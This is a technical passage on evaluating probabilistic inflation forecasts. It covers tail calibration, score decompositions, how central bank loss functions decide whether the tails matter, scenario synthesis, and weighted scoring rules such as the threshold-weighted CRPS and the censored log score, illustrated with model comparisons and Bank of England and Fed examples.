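A forecast can have a flat PIT histogram and still be wrong about extreme inflation. Suppose inflation follows model A's distribution. Each year a forecaster tosses a coin and issues an equal mixture of A's distribution and the same distribution shifted by 1 point, up after heads and down after tails. The two errors cancel exactly, so the PIT values are uniform. But the forecasts give inflation above 4.5% an average probability of 5.1%, when the true frequency is 2.3%. For inflation above 5.5%, the average forecast probability is nearly five times the true frequency.

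Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, use a forecaster of this kind to show the limits of the PIT, and propose a separate definition for the tail. The probability of a very high outcome is the probability of passing a threshold t, multiplied by the probability of going that far given that t has been passed. A forecast is tail calibrated if it gets both parts right as t moves towards the highest possible outcome. Real records contain few extremes, so Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, define it at a fixed threshold, with two conditions:

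- **Occurrence:** the share of outcomes above t equals the average probability that the forecasts gave to passing t.
- **Severity:** among the outcomes above t, the conditional PIT values are uniform, where the conditional PIT is (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

With a threshold of 4%, model B gives a 15.9% probability of an exceedance and the true frequency is 6.7%, so the occurrence ratio is 0.42. For model C, the ratio is about 50. If inflation comes in at 4.5%, the conditional PIT is 0.66 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.98 for C. Given that inflation exceeds 4%, C puts almost all of the probability just above 4%, so its conditional PIT values cluster near 1.

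Neither condition is enough alone. A forecast that halves the correct probability of every outcome above 4% gets the severity right but the occurrence wrong. Allen and colleagues describe a forecaster with the opposite problem, who knows how often volatile periods occur but not when. This forecaster's average probability of passing any threshold is right. But high outcomes come mostly from volatile periods, when the forecast distribution is usually too narrow, so the forecasts understate how far inflation will rise above the threshold.

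To check both conditions in one diagram, Wessel and colleagues multiply the u-quantile of the conditional PIT values by the occurrence ratio and plot the result against u. A tail-calibrated forecast gives a line close to the diagonal. The line's height at u = 1 shows the occurrence ratio, and its shape before that point shows the severity. For the lower tail, the evaluator can reverse the signs of inflation and the forecasts and repeat the exercise.

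In their application to British wind speeds, simple statistical models, neural networks and generative models all failed this check. Penalizing tail miscalibration during training improved the forecasts of extreme winds but worsened calibration for ordinary ones. The failure of the more flexible models is a reason not to assume that an elaborate inflation model has reliable tails.

A good average score does not guarantee that the tails are right either. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no proper scoring rule can reliably separate the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tail behaviour, and show that using several scores together does not help. A forecaster can mix in a tiny share of a distribution with much thicker tails, which barely changes the expected score but greatly changes the probabilities of the most extreme outcomes.

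The main limit on tail checks for inflation is the small amount of data. If inflation exceeds a threshold in 5% of months, the US record of 470 months contains only about 23 such months, and most of them may come from one or two episodes. It is better to use several moderate thresholds than one extreme one, and to report how many separate episodes exceed each.

### Splitting a score into three parts

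A proper score combines a penalty for miscalibration with a credit for being informative, and a score decomposition measures the two separately. The evaluator regresses the outcomes on the forecasts and uses the fitted values as recalibrated forecasts. The decomposition then needs three average scores: S for the original forecasts, S_C for the recalibrated ones and S_R for a constant forecast, the best single number for the whole sample. Then

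S = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty,

where miscalibration is S − S_C, discrimination is S_R − S_C, and uncertainty is S_R. Miscalibration is the improvement available from correcting the forecasts, so it should be low. Discrimination is the advantage of the corrected forecasts over a constant, so it should be high.

The earlier example with a signal shows why the split is useful. The signal has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the unpredictable part of inflation has a standard deviation of 0.6. The scores below are expected squared errors for three forecasters of the mean.

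| Forecaster | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts 2.5% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Uses the signal correctly | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Reacts twice as much as the signal justifies | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The first and last forecasters have the same score, but only the last has useful information. Halving that forecaster's reactions would make the forecasts as good as possible, whereas adjusting a forecast that never changes would not improve it.

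The same method works for quantiles, using the pinball loss and quantile regression. Models B and C each forecast a constant 95% quantile, so they have no discrimination, and their excess losses of 0.023 and 0.054 over model A come entirely from miscalibration.

Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, developed tests for whether two forecasts differ in one of the score's components. Using daily US stock returns, they showed that a calibration test alone can mislead. A simple forecast, the 1% quantile of the last 250 days' returns, passed a standard calibration test, while a model using intraday data failed it. But the simple forecast's average pinball loss was 27% higher because its discrimination was less than a third of the model's.

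Dimitriadis and Puke also compared two surveys of US inflation one year ahead, the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Michigan survey of households, across 154 quarters from 1982 to 2020. The professionals had the lower average squared error, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.284), in line with Patton's earlier comparison. Calibration was similar in the two surveys, but the professionals' discrimination was significantly better (p = 0.037). They could not reject the hypothesis that the household forecasts had no discrimination.

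The professionals' advantage is plausible, since they follow the data for a living, but the evidence is moderate. The p-value of 0.037 is weaker evidence because it is one of three comparisons, and the sample stops before the inflation surge of 2021–2022. The recalibration also uses the whole sample, so it measures information that a user could have extracted only with hindsight. The surveys supplied point forecasts, so the result does not show whether professionals are better at judging the risk of very high inflation. Similar tests can be applied to outer quantiles, but in Dimitriadis and Puke's simulations with 500 observations, their power fell as the quantile became more extreme.

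## Deciding whether the tails matter more than the median for policy

Scores and calibration tests have less power in the tails, so an evaluator who concentrates on the tails gets less certain results. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the forecast is for. The main official use of inflation forecasts is setting interest rates, and under one standard set of assumptions only the centre of the distribution affects that decision.

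### The case for the centre

Suppose a central bank aims for 2% inflation and measures its loss by the squared distance from the target. A miss of 2 points is then four times as bad as a miss of 1 point, and inflation above the target is as bad as inflation below it. With π for inflation, π* for the target and E for the expected value, the expected loss is the squared bias plus the variance:

E[(π − π*)²] = (E[π] − π*)² + Var(π).

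Suppose also that the economy is linear, so that a given rise in interest rates lowers inflation by the same amount whatever else happens. Policy then shifts the whole distribution without changing its variance, so the best the bank can do is bring the mean to 2%.

Models A, B and C all have a mean of 2.5%, so the bank would tighten policy to lower inflation by half a point whichever model it used. The expected loss that would remain differs between the models (1 for A, 2.25 for B and 0.25 for C), but this has no effect on the interest rate. Economists call this result certainty equivalence, because the bank can act as if the mean were certain. Herbert Simon proved it in 1956 for plans that cover many periods, and Henri Theil generalised it in 1957.

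When certainty equivalence holds, the squared error of the mean forecast is the right score, and the CRPS can mislead. The earlier forecast whose median was 0.315 points too high has the same expected CRPS as B. A bank using B would set the right interest rate, while one using the biased forecast would push mean inflation down to about 1.7% and have a 10% higher expected loss.

The result applies to the mean, which differs from the median when the distribution is skewed. In the Bank of England's July 2026 *Monetary Policy Report*, the central projection for inflation in the third quarter of 2027 was 2.6%, with 2.4% in a milder scenario and 4.1% in an adverse one. The Bank attached no probabilities to these figures, but if the central projection has a probability of 50% and each scenario 25%, the median is 2.6% and the mean is 2.9%. Raising the adverse figure to 6.1% would lift the mean to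 3.4% without changing the median. The upper tail therefore affects policy even under the assumptions that most favour the centre, and an evaluator should score the means by squared error as well as the medians by pinball loss.

Certainty equivalence also requires the bank to know how strongly its policy affects inflation. William Brainard showed in 1967 that a bank unsure of this should usually change rates by less. If a one-point rise in interest rates lowers inflation by 0.5 points on average, and the standard deviation of that effect is 0.25 points, the best rate change is 80% of the certainty-equivalent one. The spread of an inflation forecast does not measure this uncertainty, so it gives no reason to prefer A to B or C.

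### When the spread changes the decision

The spread starts to matter when a miss on one side is worse than an equal miss on the other. Suppose the bank's squared loss counts four times as much above the target as below it. Lowering the whole distribution a little reduces the expected loss from overshooting and raises the expected loss from undershooting. The two effects balance when the expected overshoot is a quarter of the expected undershoot. For a normal distribution, this happens when the mean is 0.55 standard deviations below the target. The bank would therefore aim for 1.45% if it trusts A, 1.18% if it trusts B and 1.73% if it trusts C.

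The table shows the mean inflation rate that each forecast would lead to when A is true, and how much higher the expected loss would be than with A.

| Forecast used | Mean inflation, symmetric loss | Extra loss | Mean inflation, overshoots cost four times as much | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00% | none | 1.45% | none |
| B (too wide) | 2.00% | none | 1.18% | 7% |
| C (too narrow) | 2.00% | none | 1.73% | 8% |
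| Median 0.315 points too high | 1.69% | 10% | 1.14% | 9% |

Under the asymmetric loss, a wrong spread increases the loss nearly as much as the bias does. But weighting overshoots four times as heavily as undershoots is a strong asymmetry for a central bank. The British government's remit makes the 2% target symmetric, so a Bank of England official who used that weighting would be departing from it.

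Even a central bank with symmetric preferences may need to consider the spread of its forecast, because the economy may not be linear. For example, central banks can't cut interest rates far below zero. Suppose a bank near this lower bound can fully offset upward pressure on inflation but only half of any downward pressure. If a push of 1 point in either direction is equally likely, inflation will end up either on target or half a point below it, so the average miss is −0.25 points. With pushes of 2 points, the average miss is −0.5. The bank should therefore ease policy in advance, and by more when the forecast is wider. This mattered somewhat in Britain in mid-2021, when Bank Rate was 0.1%, but matters much less in late 2026, with the rate at 4%.

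The link between inflation and slack (spare capacity in the economy) may also be curved. If output one point above capacity raises inflation by 0.8 points and output one point below lowers it by 0.2, an equal chance of each raises expected inflation by 0.3 points. A forecaster who allows for the curve will already include this effect in the mean forecast. But policy then changes the spread of inflation as well as the mean, because keeping the economy away from the steep part of the curve makes high inflation less likely.

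Large misses can also shift people's expectations. The adverse case in the Bank of England's July scenarios assumes that oil prices are on average about 30% higher, and gas prices about 60% higher, than in the central projection. Long-run expectations drift upwards in this case, so knock-on effects through wages and prices add a little over 1 percentage point to inflation at their peak, compared with 0.2 points in the central projection. The size of this effect is an assumption, and in July the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee saw few signs of it in the data. But drifting expectations are probably the best current reason for a central bank to look beyond the mean, because they make one large miss worse than several small ones.

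Garga, Herbst and colleagues, in *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications*, suggest that a baseline forecast may be enough to guide policy when risks are balanced, and that risk management becomes important when they are asymmetric. This rule is useful only if "balanced" refers to consequences as well as probabilities. B's distribution is symmetric, but the bank with the asymmetric loss still needs to know that distribution's spread.

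### The central banker as a risk manager

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, described monetary policy as risk management. Lutz Kilian and Simone Manganelli built a model of this idea in *The Central Banker as a Risk Manager* (2008). Their central banker is content while inflation stays between a lower limit π_L and an upper limit π_H, and dislikes inflation outside that range. With f for the forecast density, the two risks are

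- upside risk: ∫ (π − π_H)^β f(π) dπ, over inflation rates above π_H,
- downside risk: ∫ (π_L − π)^α f(π) dπ, over inflation rates below π_L.

The powers α and β describe how much the size of a miss matters. At zero, each risk is the probability that inflation leaves the range on that side. At one, it is the expected distance outside the range, and above one, large misses count disproportionately.

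If the banker's loss grows with the square of the distance outside the range, the best policy equalizes the expected distances above and below the range, each weighted by how much the banker dislikes misses on that side. The table gives these distances, in percentage points, for a range of 1% to 3%.

| Model | Expected distance above 3% | Expected distance below 1% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
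| A | 0.198 | 0.029 | 0.168 |
| B | 0.381 | 0.125 | 0.256 |
| C | 0.042 | 0.000 | 0.041 |

The three models have the same mean, but the balance of risks is six times as large under B as under C. A central banker who relied on C would see little reason to tighten policy.

If the range shrinks to a single target and both sides have equal weight, the difference between the two expected distances equals the mean minus the target. The model then reduces to certainty equivalence, and the banker follows a Taylor rule, a formula that sets the interest rate from the inflation gap and the output gap. Kilian and Manganelli could therefore test the standard assumption of symmetric quadratic preferences against a more general one. They rejected the standard assumption for the Greenspan years. The Fed's decisions looked more like a weighing of upside and downside risks than a response to expected inflation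 and output.

This is good evidence that the Fed paid attention to more than the mean, but weaker evidence about its preferences. The test estimates preferences from the interest rates the Fed chose, and a bank with symmetric preferences in a nonlinear economy could have made similar choices. It also covers only one chairman's tenure.

De Polis, Melosi and Petrella (2024), in *The taming of the skew*, find that US inflation risk is often asymmetric and that the asymmetry changes over time. In their model, the best policy pushes expectations in the opposite direction to the risk. A forecast with the right mean and spread but the wrong skew would mislead a policymaker who followed it.

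### From costs to quantiles and probabilities

Most users of inflation forecasts can only prepare for inflation, not influence it. Take a city council that budgets for contracts linked to consumer prices. Under-predicting inflation by a point costs it four times as much as over-predicting by a point, because it has to borrow at short notice. The pinball loss at the 80% level weights the two errors in the same proportion, 0.8 to 0.2, so the council should plan for the 80% quantile. In the running example, planning for the median would cost an average of 1.99 units a year. Planning for the 80% quantile would cost 1.40 using A's forecast, 1.51 using B's and 1.54 using C's. Even a forecast with a seriously wrong spread is much more useful to this council than the median alone.

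If an under-prediction causes r times as much loss as an over-prediction of the same size, the right quantile is r/(1 + r). A ratio of 9 gives the 90% quantile and a ratio of 19 gives the 95% quantile. Ranking models by their 95% quantiles therefore suits users whose losses are very asymmetric. Many users have milder asymmetries, and for them the quantiles between 60% and 85% matter more than the tails.

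Other decisions are all-or-nothing. Suppose a firm would lose €100 if inflation exceeded 4%, and can insure against that loss. Without insurance, its expected loss is €100 times the probability of inflation above 4%. Under the cost-loss rule, the firm should therefore buy insurance when that probability exceeds the price divided by the loss. The true probability is 6.7%, but the forecast is 15.9% under B and 0.1% under C. The table shows what a firm that follows each model would pay on average.

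| Price of insurance | Cost-loss ratio | Following A | Following B | Following C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2 | 2% | buys, €2.00 | buys, €2.00 | goes without, €6.70 |
| €5 | 5% | buys, €5.00 | buys, €5.00 | goes without, €6.70 |
| €10 | 10% | goes without, €6.70 | buys, €10.00 | goes without, €6.70 |
| €20 | 20% | goes without, €6.70 | goes without, €6.70 | goes without, €6.70 |

Plotting the average cost against the cost-loss ratio gives one curve for each model. This plot is a Murphy diagram for the event, like the one Ehm and colleagues use for a quantile. A's curve is never above the other two, so no firm does better by following B or C. The curves for B and C cross at a ratio of 6.7%. B is at least as good as C for firms with lower ratios, and C is at least as good as B for firms with higher ones.

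A single score hides this disagreement. The Brier score for inflation above 4% averages over all cost-loss ratios from 0 to 1 with equal weight. B's expected Brier score is 0.0084 worse than A's and C's is 0.0043 worse, so the score ranks C above B even though C treats inflation above 4% as practically impossible. Users whose protection costs little relative to the loss it prevents would strongly prefer B. The CRPS likewise weights every threshold and every ratio equally. Weighted scores, covered in the next section, can favour particular users.

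In real records the crossing point is uncertain, because the curves for B and C cross at the observed frequency of inflation above 4%. With 40 independent forecasts, there is a 24% chance that inflation exceeds 4% at most once. The curves would then cross at 2.5% or lower, and C would appear to suit many firms that it would harm.

### Two readings of the British inflation surge

The Bank of England's mid-2021 inflation forecasts fell more than 8 percentage points short of the 11.1% peak. One explanation is that the central forecast was wrong, which would call for a better model of the economy. Another is that the central forecast was reasonable but the upper tail was too thin, which would call for a better account of risk.

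The Bank of England attributed about half of the peak error to energy prices that rose after the forecast, and most of the rest to other global factors. Its staff estimated this by re-running the forecasts as if they had known about the shocks in advance. They also compared the Bank's record with an autoregression, a Bayesian vector autoregression, a mechanical run of the Bank's main economic model and a survey of outside forecasters. None of these would have been more accurate over the past decade, and all became less accurate after 2020. This is fairly strong evidence that no sensible central forecast made in mid-2021 would have been close to 11%.

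The upper tail is harder to excuse. The Bank's forecasts take energy prices from futures markets, and its evaluation separates errors in such assumptions from errors in the models. That is fair when judging a central projection, but a predictive distribution should include the chance that the assumptions fail. If the forecast was normal with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, like B's, a miss of 8 points would have a probability of about one in 20 million. Under a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same scale, the probability would be about one in 340. The two forecasts have the same centre and would be hard to tell apart using data from ordinary years.

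A thicker tail might not have changed policy much. Monetary policy can't influence world energy prices, so raising interest rates earlier would mainly have limited the knock-on effects on wages and other prices, which turned out to be important. After 2022 the Bank's medium-term forecasts for inflation and wage growth were repeatedly too low, and the shocks that explain the peak in inflation can't fully account for this. Repeated errors in one direction suggest that the centre of the forecast distribution was wrong, perhaps because firms had changed how they set prices and wages.

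The most plausible explanation is that the peak was mainly a tail event, while the forecasts missed the slow decline afterwards mainly because their centre was wrong. A single score for the whole period would mix these two problems together. Splitting the record by forecast date and plotting the PIT values in order would at least show whether the later forecasts kept missing on the same side.

### Scenarios in place of probabilities

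Since the inflation surge, central banks have relied more on scenarios, which are forecasts based on alternative assumptions, usually with an explanation of how events would unfold. The Bank of England began publishing them regularly in November 2025. Its April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) gave three scenarios and no central projection because the conflict in the Middle East had made energy prices so uncertain. The central projection returned in July, alongside the milder and adverse scenarios.

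The July fan chart still shows probabilities, but they come only from forecast errors since 2004, excluding the pandemic. The committee no longer uses the chart's skew to express its view of the risks. In July it judged that strong inflationary pressure was more likely than weak pressure, and the fan did not reflect that judgement. Checking the fans' calibration therefore no longer tests the committee's view of the risks.

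Scenarios help with decisions because they connect a risk with its causes and a policy response. In the July report, simple policy rules implied interest rates above the market's expected path in the adverse scenario. In the central and milder cases, the rates were similar to that path for a year and lower afterwards. Members had to weigh the harm of doing too little against the harm of doing too much, and they voted 6–3 to keep Bank Rate at 3.75%. But weighing those harms also requires probabilities, which the scenarios lack.

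Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, a Federal Reserve working paper, that scenarios and predictive distributions complement each other. In their words, "the density describes the risks, and the loss function weights them". Fed staff have long presented scenarios without probabilities alongside unexplained distributions, so a policymaker could not learn from either how likely a financial recession was.

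Their proposed link is scenario synthesis. It turns the baseline and each scenario into a density and looks for the weighted mixture that comes closest to a reference distribution, such as a survey or a statistical forecast. With f for the mixture and p for the reference, the measure of closeness is

∫ f(y)p(y) / (f(y) + p(y)) dy.

This is the average probability that an observer who initially considers the mixture and the reference equally likely sources would assign to the mixture after seeing an outcome drawn from the reference. Its maximum is 0.5, which it reaches when the two distributions are identical.

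The results depend heavily on the reference distribution. Adrian and colleagues applied the method to the Fed staff's growth scenarios of December 2007, the month in which the recession began. One reference, from the New York Fed, gave a 25% probability to negative growth over the coming year, and the other, from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, gave 7%. The "credit crunch" scenario received a weight of 24% with the New York Fed's distribution and about 1% with the survey's. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match, the mixture scored 69% against the New York Fed's distribution and 75% against the survey's, even though the survey had given negative growth a much lower probability.

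Adding inflation makes the scenarios harder to match. For December 2018, a calmer period, the mixture scored 96% when the target was growth alone and 80% when core inflation was added. The weight on the foreign slowdown scenario, which has weaker growth and lower inflation, rose from 17% to 38%.

In *Making scenarios add up*, Brignone, Goel and colleagues (2026) at the Bank of England applied the method to the three April scenarios, using a survey of British firms as the reference for inflation one year ahead. Scenario A assumed a short energy shock, B a longer one with modest knock-on effects, and C a severe one with strong knock-on effects. The method gave nearly two-thirds of the weight to B, a third to C and almost none to A. Together the scenarios covered 99% of the risks in the survey's distribution, compared with 87% to 89% without C.

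Brignone and colleagues measured coverage only between the 10% and 90% quantiles, so the 99% figure excludes the tails as this report defines them. A set of scenarios could score equally well while missing every outcome in the top tenth of the distribution. The result is therefore good evidence for including C in the set, but it provides no evidence that the set covered extreme inflation.

The method has also reached the euro area. A Banque de France article weighted scenarios against the ECB's survey of forecasters, because each scenario implied a different best path for interest rates. *Looking beyond the baseline* (Zimic, 2026), a November post on the ECB's blog, presented scenario synthesis as a way to assess risks.

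The ECB has also noted that a few scenarios can approximate a distribution, and that two equally likely scenarios, one upside and one downside, can represent a symmetric one. For model A, scenarios of 1.5% and 3.5% would reproduce the mean and the variance exactly. A bank with a quadratic loss needs nothing more, but the pair gives no probability to inflation above 4%, so it can't help the firm decide whether to buy insurance.

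Opinions differ on how far central banks should replace distributions with scenarios in their public communication. The Bernanke review favoured scenarios over fan charts. Adrian (2026), in *Current Issues in Forward Guidance*, recommends that central banks use scenarios to explain how policy would respond to events, instead of publishing a single path for interest rates. Bauer, Berge and colleagues (2025) reviewed the available tools for the Fed's strategy assessment and found no settled best practice for communicating risk.

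For evaluation, the main drawback is that nobody can score a scenario without a probability. The weights from scenario synthesis are a poor substitute. Adrian and colleagues warn that they equal probabilities only when all the scenarios come from one model and their assumptions cover every possibility without overlapping. The mixture is also fitted to the reference, so its score would mostly measure how good the reference was. It is simpler to score the reference directly and use the scenarios to explain its tails.

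In July 2026, the Bank of England's adverse scenario had inflation peaking at 4.5% in the second quarter of 2027, and the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) called outcomes above that scenario possible but less likely. Just over three months later, according to the November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), energy prices had risen much further and the MPC expected inflation of around 5% by the middle of 2027, above the adverse scenario's peak. It had also voted to raise Bank Rate to 4%. Because the committee gave no probability for outcomes above the adverse scenario in July, an evaluator can't tell whether it assessed the upper tail well or seriously underestimated it.

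## Giving the tails more weight without distorting the ranking

Comparing forecasts only when inflation was extreme, to find out who predicted a surge, favours the wrong forecasts. In the running example, the overly wide model B got a better CRPS and a better log score than the true model A when inflation was 6%. B also has the advantage over less rare outcomes. If an evaluator keeps only the years with inflation above 4%, B has the best expected log score at 2.2, compared with 2.9 for A and 8.0 for C.

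An alarmist who forecasts a median of 5% every year, with A's standard deviation, has an expected log score of 1.2 over the years above 4%, the best of the four forecasters. Over all years the alarmist's expected score is 4.5, far worse than A's 1.4 and C's 2.2.

### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma*, by Lerch and colleagues, named the problem that if the public judges forecasters only after disasters, the best strategy is to always predict disaster. They simulated 10,000 outcomes in which a third of the variance was predictable. One forecaster used the predictable part correctly, another repeated the long-run distribution every time, and an "extremist" used the predictable part but added 2.5 long-run standard deviations to every forecast. The average CRPS, where lower is better, was 0.46 for the first, 0.57 for the second and 2.05 for the extremist. Among the highest 5% of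 outcomes, the averages were 0.96, 1.48 and 0.79, so the extremist came first.

The cause is that selecting outcomes makes a proper score improper. Dropping the ordinary years ranks forecasts in the same way as multiplying each year's score by a weight w(y) that is 1 for an extreme outcome y and 0 otherwise. With g for the true density, the forecast density that minimises the expected value of w(y) times the log score is

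w(y)g(y) / ∫ w(x)g(x) dx.

With a weight of 1 above 4% and 0 below, the density with the best expected score gives no probability to inflation at or below 4%. A forecaster who knew the true distribution would therefore have to misreport it to get that score.

The dilemma is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. In the simulation, when the predictable part of the outcome was large, the correct forecaster scored best even among the extreme outcomes, because the forecasts had already moved most of the way towards the extremes. Inflation a year ahead is much less predictable than that. An evaluator can, however, safely select quarters by what forecasters knew at the time, such as those that followed a jump in oil prices or those in which a model's own forecast was high.

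Lerch and colleagues then turned to US inflation, measured by the quarterly change in the GDP price index from the first quarter of 1985 to the second quarter of 2011. They defined high inflation as a quarterly rate above 0.98%, about 4% a year, and roughly 10% of the quarters met this definition. They compared an autoregression (AR) and a vector autoregression (VAR), each in one version with constant coefficients and variance and another with time-varying coefficients and volatility. The table gives three forms of the average CRPS. The last two columns use the threshold-weighted CRPS, a proper score that emphasises high inflation without dropping any quarters.

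| Model | All quarters, 1 ahead | All quarters, 4 ahead | High-inflation quarters only, 1 ahead | High-inflation quarters only, 4 ahead | Threshold-weighted, 1 ahead | Threshold-weighted, 4 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR, constant | 0.167 | 0.187 | 0.214 | 0.157 | 0.026 | 0.032 |
| AR, time-varying | 0.143 | 0.156 | 0.236 | 0.179 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| VAR, constant | 0.170 | 0.198 | 0.203 | 0.147 | 0.027 | 0.033 |
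| VAR, time-varying | 0.162 | 0.201 | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.022 | 0.037 |

The time-varying AR was best over all quarters, but both constant models beat it in the high-inflation quarters. For inflation, the constant VAR had the lowest restricted score in three of the four comparisons (two scores at two horizons). Lerch and colleagues describe the constant AR as the winner on the restricted scores, which is true for GDP growth but not for inflation. Constant-variance models tended to have wider distributions in this period, so they probably did well for the same reason as B.

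The restricted scores also make every model look better at forecasting inflation four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead, which is hard to believe. Under the threshold-weighted CRPS, the time-varying AR ranks first again, and the one-quarter-ahead forecasts score at least as well as the four-quarter-ahead ones.

### Weighting the quantiles

An evaluator can emphasise the tails and keep every quarter by weighting parts of the forecast instead of outcomes. One approach is to put weights w(t) on the pinball losses PL(t) that make up the CRPS:

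quantile-weighted CRPS = 2 ∫ w(t) PL(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

The true quantile minimises the expected pinball loss at every level, so the true distribution also minimises any weighted sum of these losses, as long as the weights are fixed and not negative. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, built a test of forecast accuracy on this principle. The usual weights are

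- 1 for every level, which gives the ordinary CRPS,
- t(1 − t) for the centre,
- (1 − t)² for the lower tail,
- t² for the upper tail,
- (2t − 1)² for both tails.

The upper-tail weight t² is 0.90 at the 95% quantile, 0.25 at the median and almost zero at the 5% quantile. With this weight, the levels at or above 90% contribute only 10% of A's expected CRPS, compared with 3.5% under equal weights. The levels between the median and 90% still dominate.

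This table compares the expected scores when A is true. The lower-tail and upper-tail weights give the same figures because all the distributions are symmetric.

| Weights on the levels | A | B against A | C against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.564 | 5% worse | 8% worse |
| Centre | 0.111 | 3% worse | 4% worse |
| One tail | 0.172 | 6% worse | 10% worse |
| Both tails | 0.122 | 11% worse | 21% worse |

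The largest of these gaps are much smaller than the 22% and 52% gaps in pinball loss at the 95% quantile. An evaluator who cares mainly about high inflation should therefore report the losses at the 90% and 95% quantiles next to the upper-tail score, because the ratio for that score can be modest even when a forecast has a large fault.

### Weighting the inflation rates

An evaluator can instead put the weights on the inflation rates x at which the CRPS measures the squared gaps between forecast and outcome:

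threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Each squared gap is a proper score for the event that inflation stays at or below x, so the weighted sum is proper too. To emphasise high inflation, the evaluator can set w(x) to 1 for rates above a threshold r and 0 below it.

*Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023) describes a simple way to compute this score from simulated draws. Every draw below the threshold is replaced by the threshold, as is the outcome if it falls below, and the ordinary CRPS is then calculated. With a threshold of 4%, an outcome of 3% becomes 4%, as does every draw under 4%. The score then depends only on how much probability the forecast placed above 4%, and how far above.

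| Model | Inflation at or below 4% | Inflation of 6% | Expected score when A is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 1.94 | 0.028 |
| B | 0.011 | 1.77 | 0.034 |
| C | 0.000 | 2.00 | 0.029 |

B still beats A when inflation is 6%, as it must, because B gave that outcome more probability. But B now scores worse than A in every ordinary year, because it gave more probability to tail outcomes that did not occur. Eighteen ordinary years cancel the advantage B gains from one year of 6%. If A's distribution is correct, inflation reaches 6% only about once in 4,300 years, so B loses in the long run.

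On the threshold-weighted CRPS, in the last column, B is 19% worse than A and C only 4% worse, whereas the quantile-weighted CRPS ranks B ahead of C. The threshold-weighted CRPS is built from Brier scores, and the Brier score for inflation above 4% also ranked C above B in the previous section. Even a forecast that gave no probability to inflation above 4% would have an expected score only 4% worse than A's. The threshold-weighted CRPS is therefore a poor main score for an evaluator who worries more about missed risks than about false alarms.

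A sharp threshold at 4% also gives identical scores to two forecasts that agree above 4%, however much they differ below it. Lerch and colleagues suggest a smooth weight instead, such as the cumulative distribution of a normal variable centred on the threshold, which gives some weight to every rate. To emphasise the tail, though, the curve has to be steep relative to the spread of the data. Their application to quarterly US inflation used a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so the weight was 0.16 at zero inflation and only 0.50 at the threshold of 0.98%. One quarter ahead, the ratio of the time-varying AR's score to the constant AR's was 0.87 with this weight, almost the same as the 0.86 for the unweighted CRPS, compared with 0.69 for the sharp threshold.

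### Weighting the log score

For the log score, the simplest idea is to count −log f(y) when inflation exceeds the threshold r and zero otherwise. This repeats the selection error. The expected score per year is 0.19 for A and 0.15 for B. A forecaster who announced every year that inflation was certain to exceed 4%, with A's shape above that rate, would score 0.01. This forecaster would be completely wrong in most years but would receive a score of zero in those years.

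In 2007, Gianni Amisano and Raffaella Giacomini proposed a test that multiplies the difference between two forecasts' log scores by a weight that depends on the outcome. Gneiting and Ranjan noted that the test "can be hedged", meaning that a forecaster can gain by reporting a distribution they don't believe. Any weight that varies with the outcome creates this incentive, though smooth weights make it weaker.

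Cees Diks, Valentyn Panchenko and Dick van Dijk corrected the fault in 2011 with the censored log score. For a threshold r it is

- −log f(y) when y is above r,
- −log F(r) when y is at or below r.

With censoring, the score for an ordinary outcome depends on how much probability the forecast gave to ordinary outcomes, but not on exactly where the outcome fell. The forecaster who is certain of inflation above 4% has F(r) = 0 and now receives an infinite score in the first year that inflation stays at or below 4%. The three models' scores in such a year are 0.07 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.001 for C. Their expected scores over all years are 0.26, 0.31 and 0.54, so C's excess over A is more than five times B's. The censored log score therefore ranks B ahead of C, whereas the threshold-weighted CRPS with the same 4% threshold ranks C ahead of B.

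The general formula replaces the threshold with any weight w between 0 and 1:

−w(y) log f(y) − (1 − w(y)) log(1 − ∫ w(x)f(x) dx).

Diks and colleagues also proposed a conditional version, which divides the density above the threshold by the total probability above it. It is proper, but it does not score that total. A forecast that gave a 50% probability to inflation above 4%, with the same shape as A beyond that point, would tie with A every year. The conditional version is useful for judging forecasts of how far inflation will go once it is high, which is the severity part of tail calibration, but it should not be used alone.

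Both versions need a density, so, like the log score, they are sensitive to how the evaluator constructs one from draws or published quantiles. Allen expects the weighted versions to be even more sensitive, and recommends a weighted CRPS for simulated forecasts.

*Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* (2025), a University of Amsterdam working paper, extends censoring from the log score to other proper scores. The censored log score and, for suitable weights, the threshold-weighted CRPS are special cases of the method. The paper reports that keeping the information about total probability gives more powerful tests for comparing forecasts in a region of interest.

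### Fixing the weights before seeing the outcomes

The ranking of B and C depends on the choice of weights, so anyone who knows the outcomes can choose weights that favour a preferred model. Choosing a threshold after a surge, at a rate that only the surge exceeded, also brings back the forecaster's dilemma, because the weight then depends on the outcome even though the formula looks proper.

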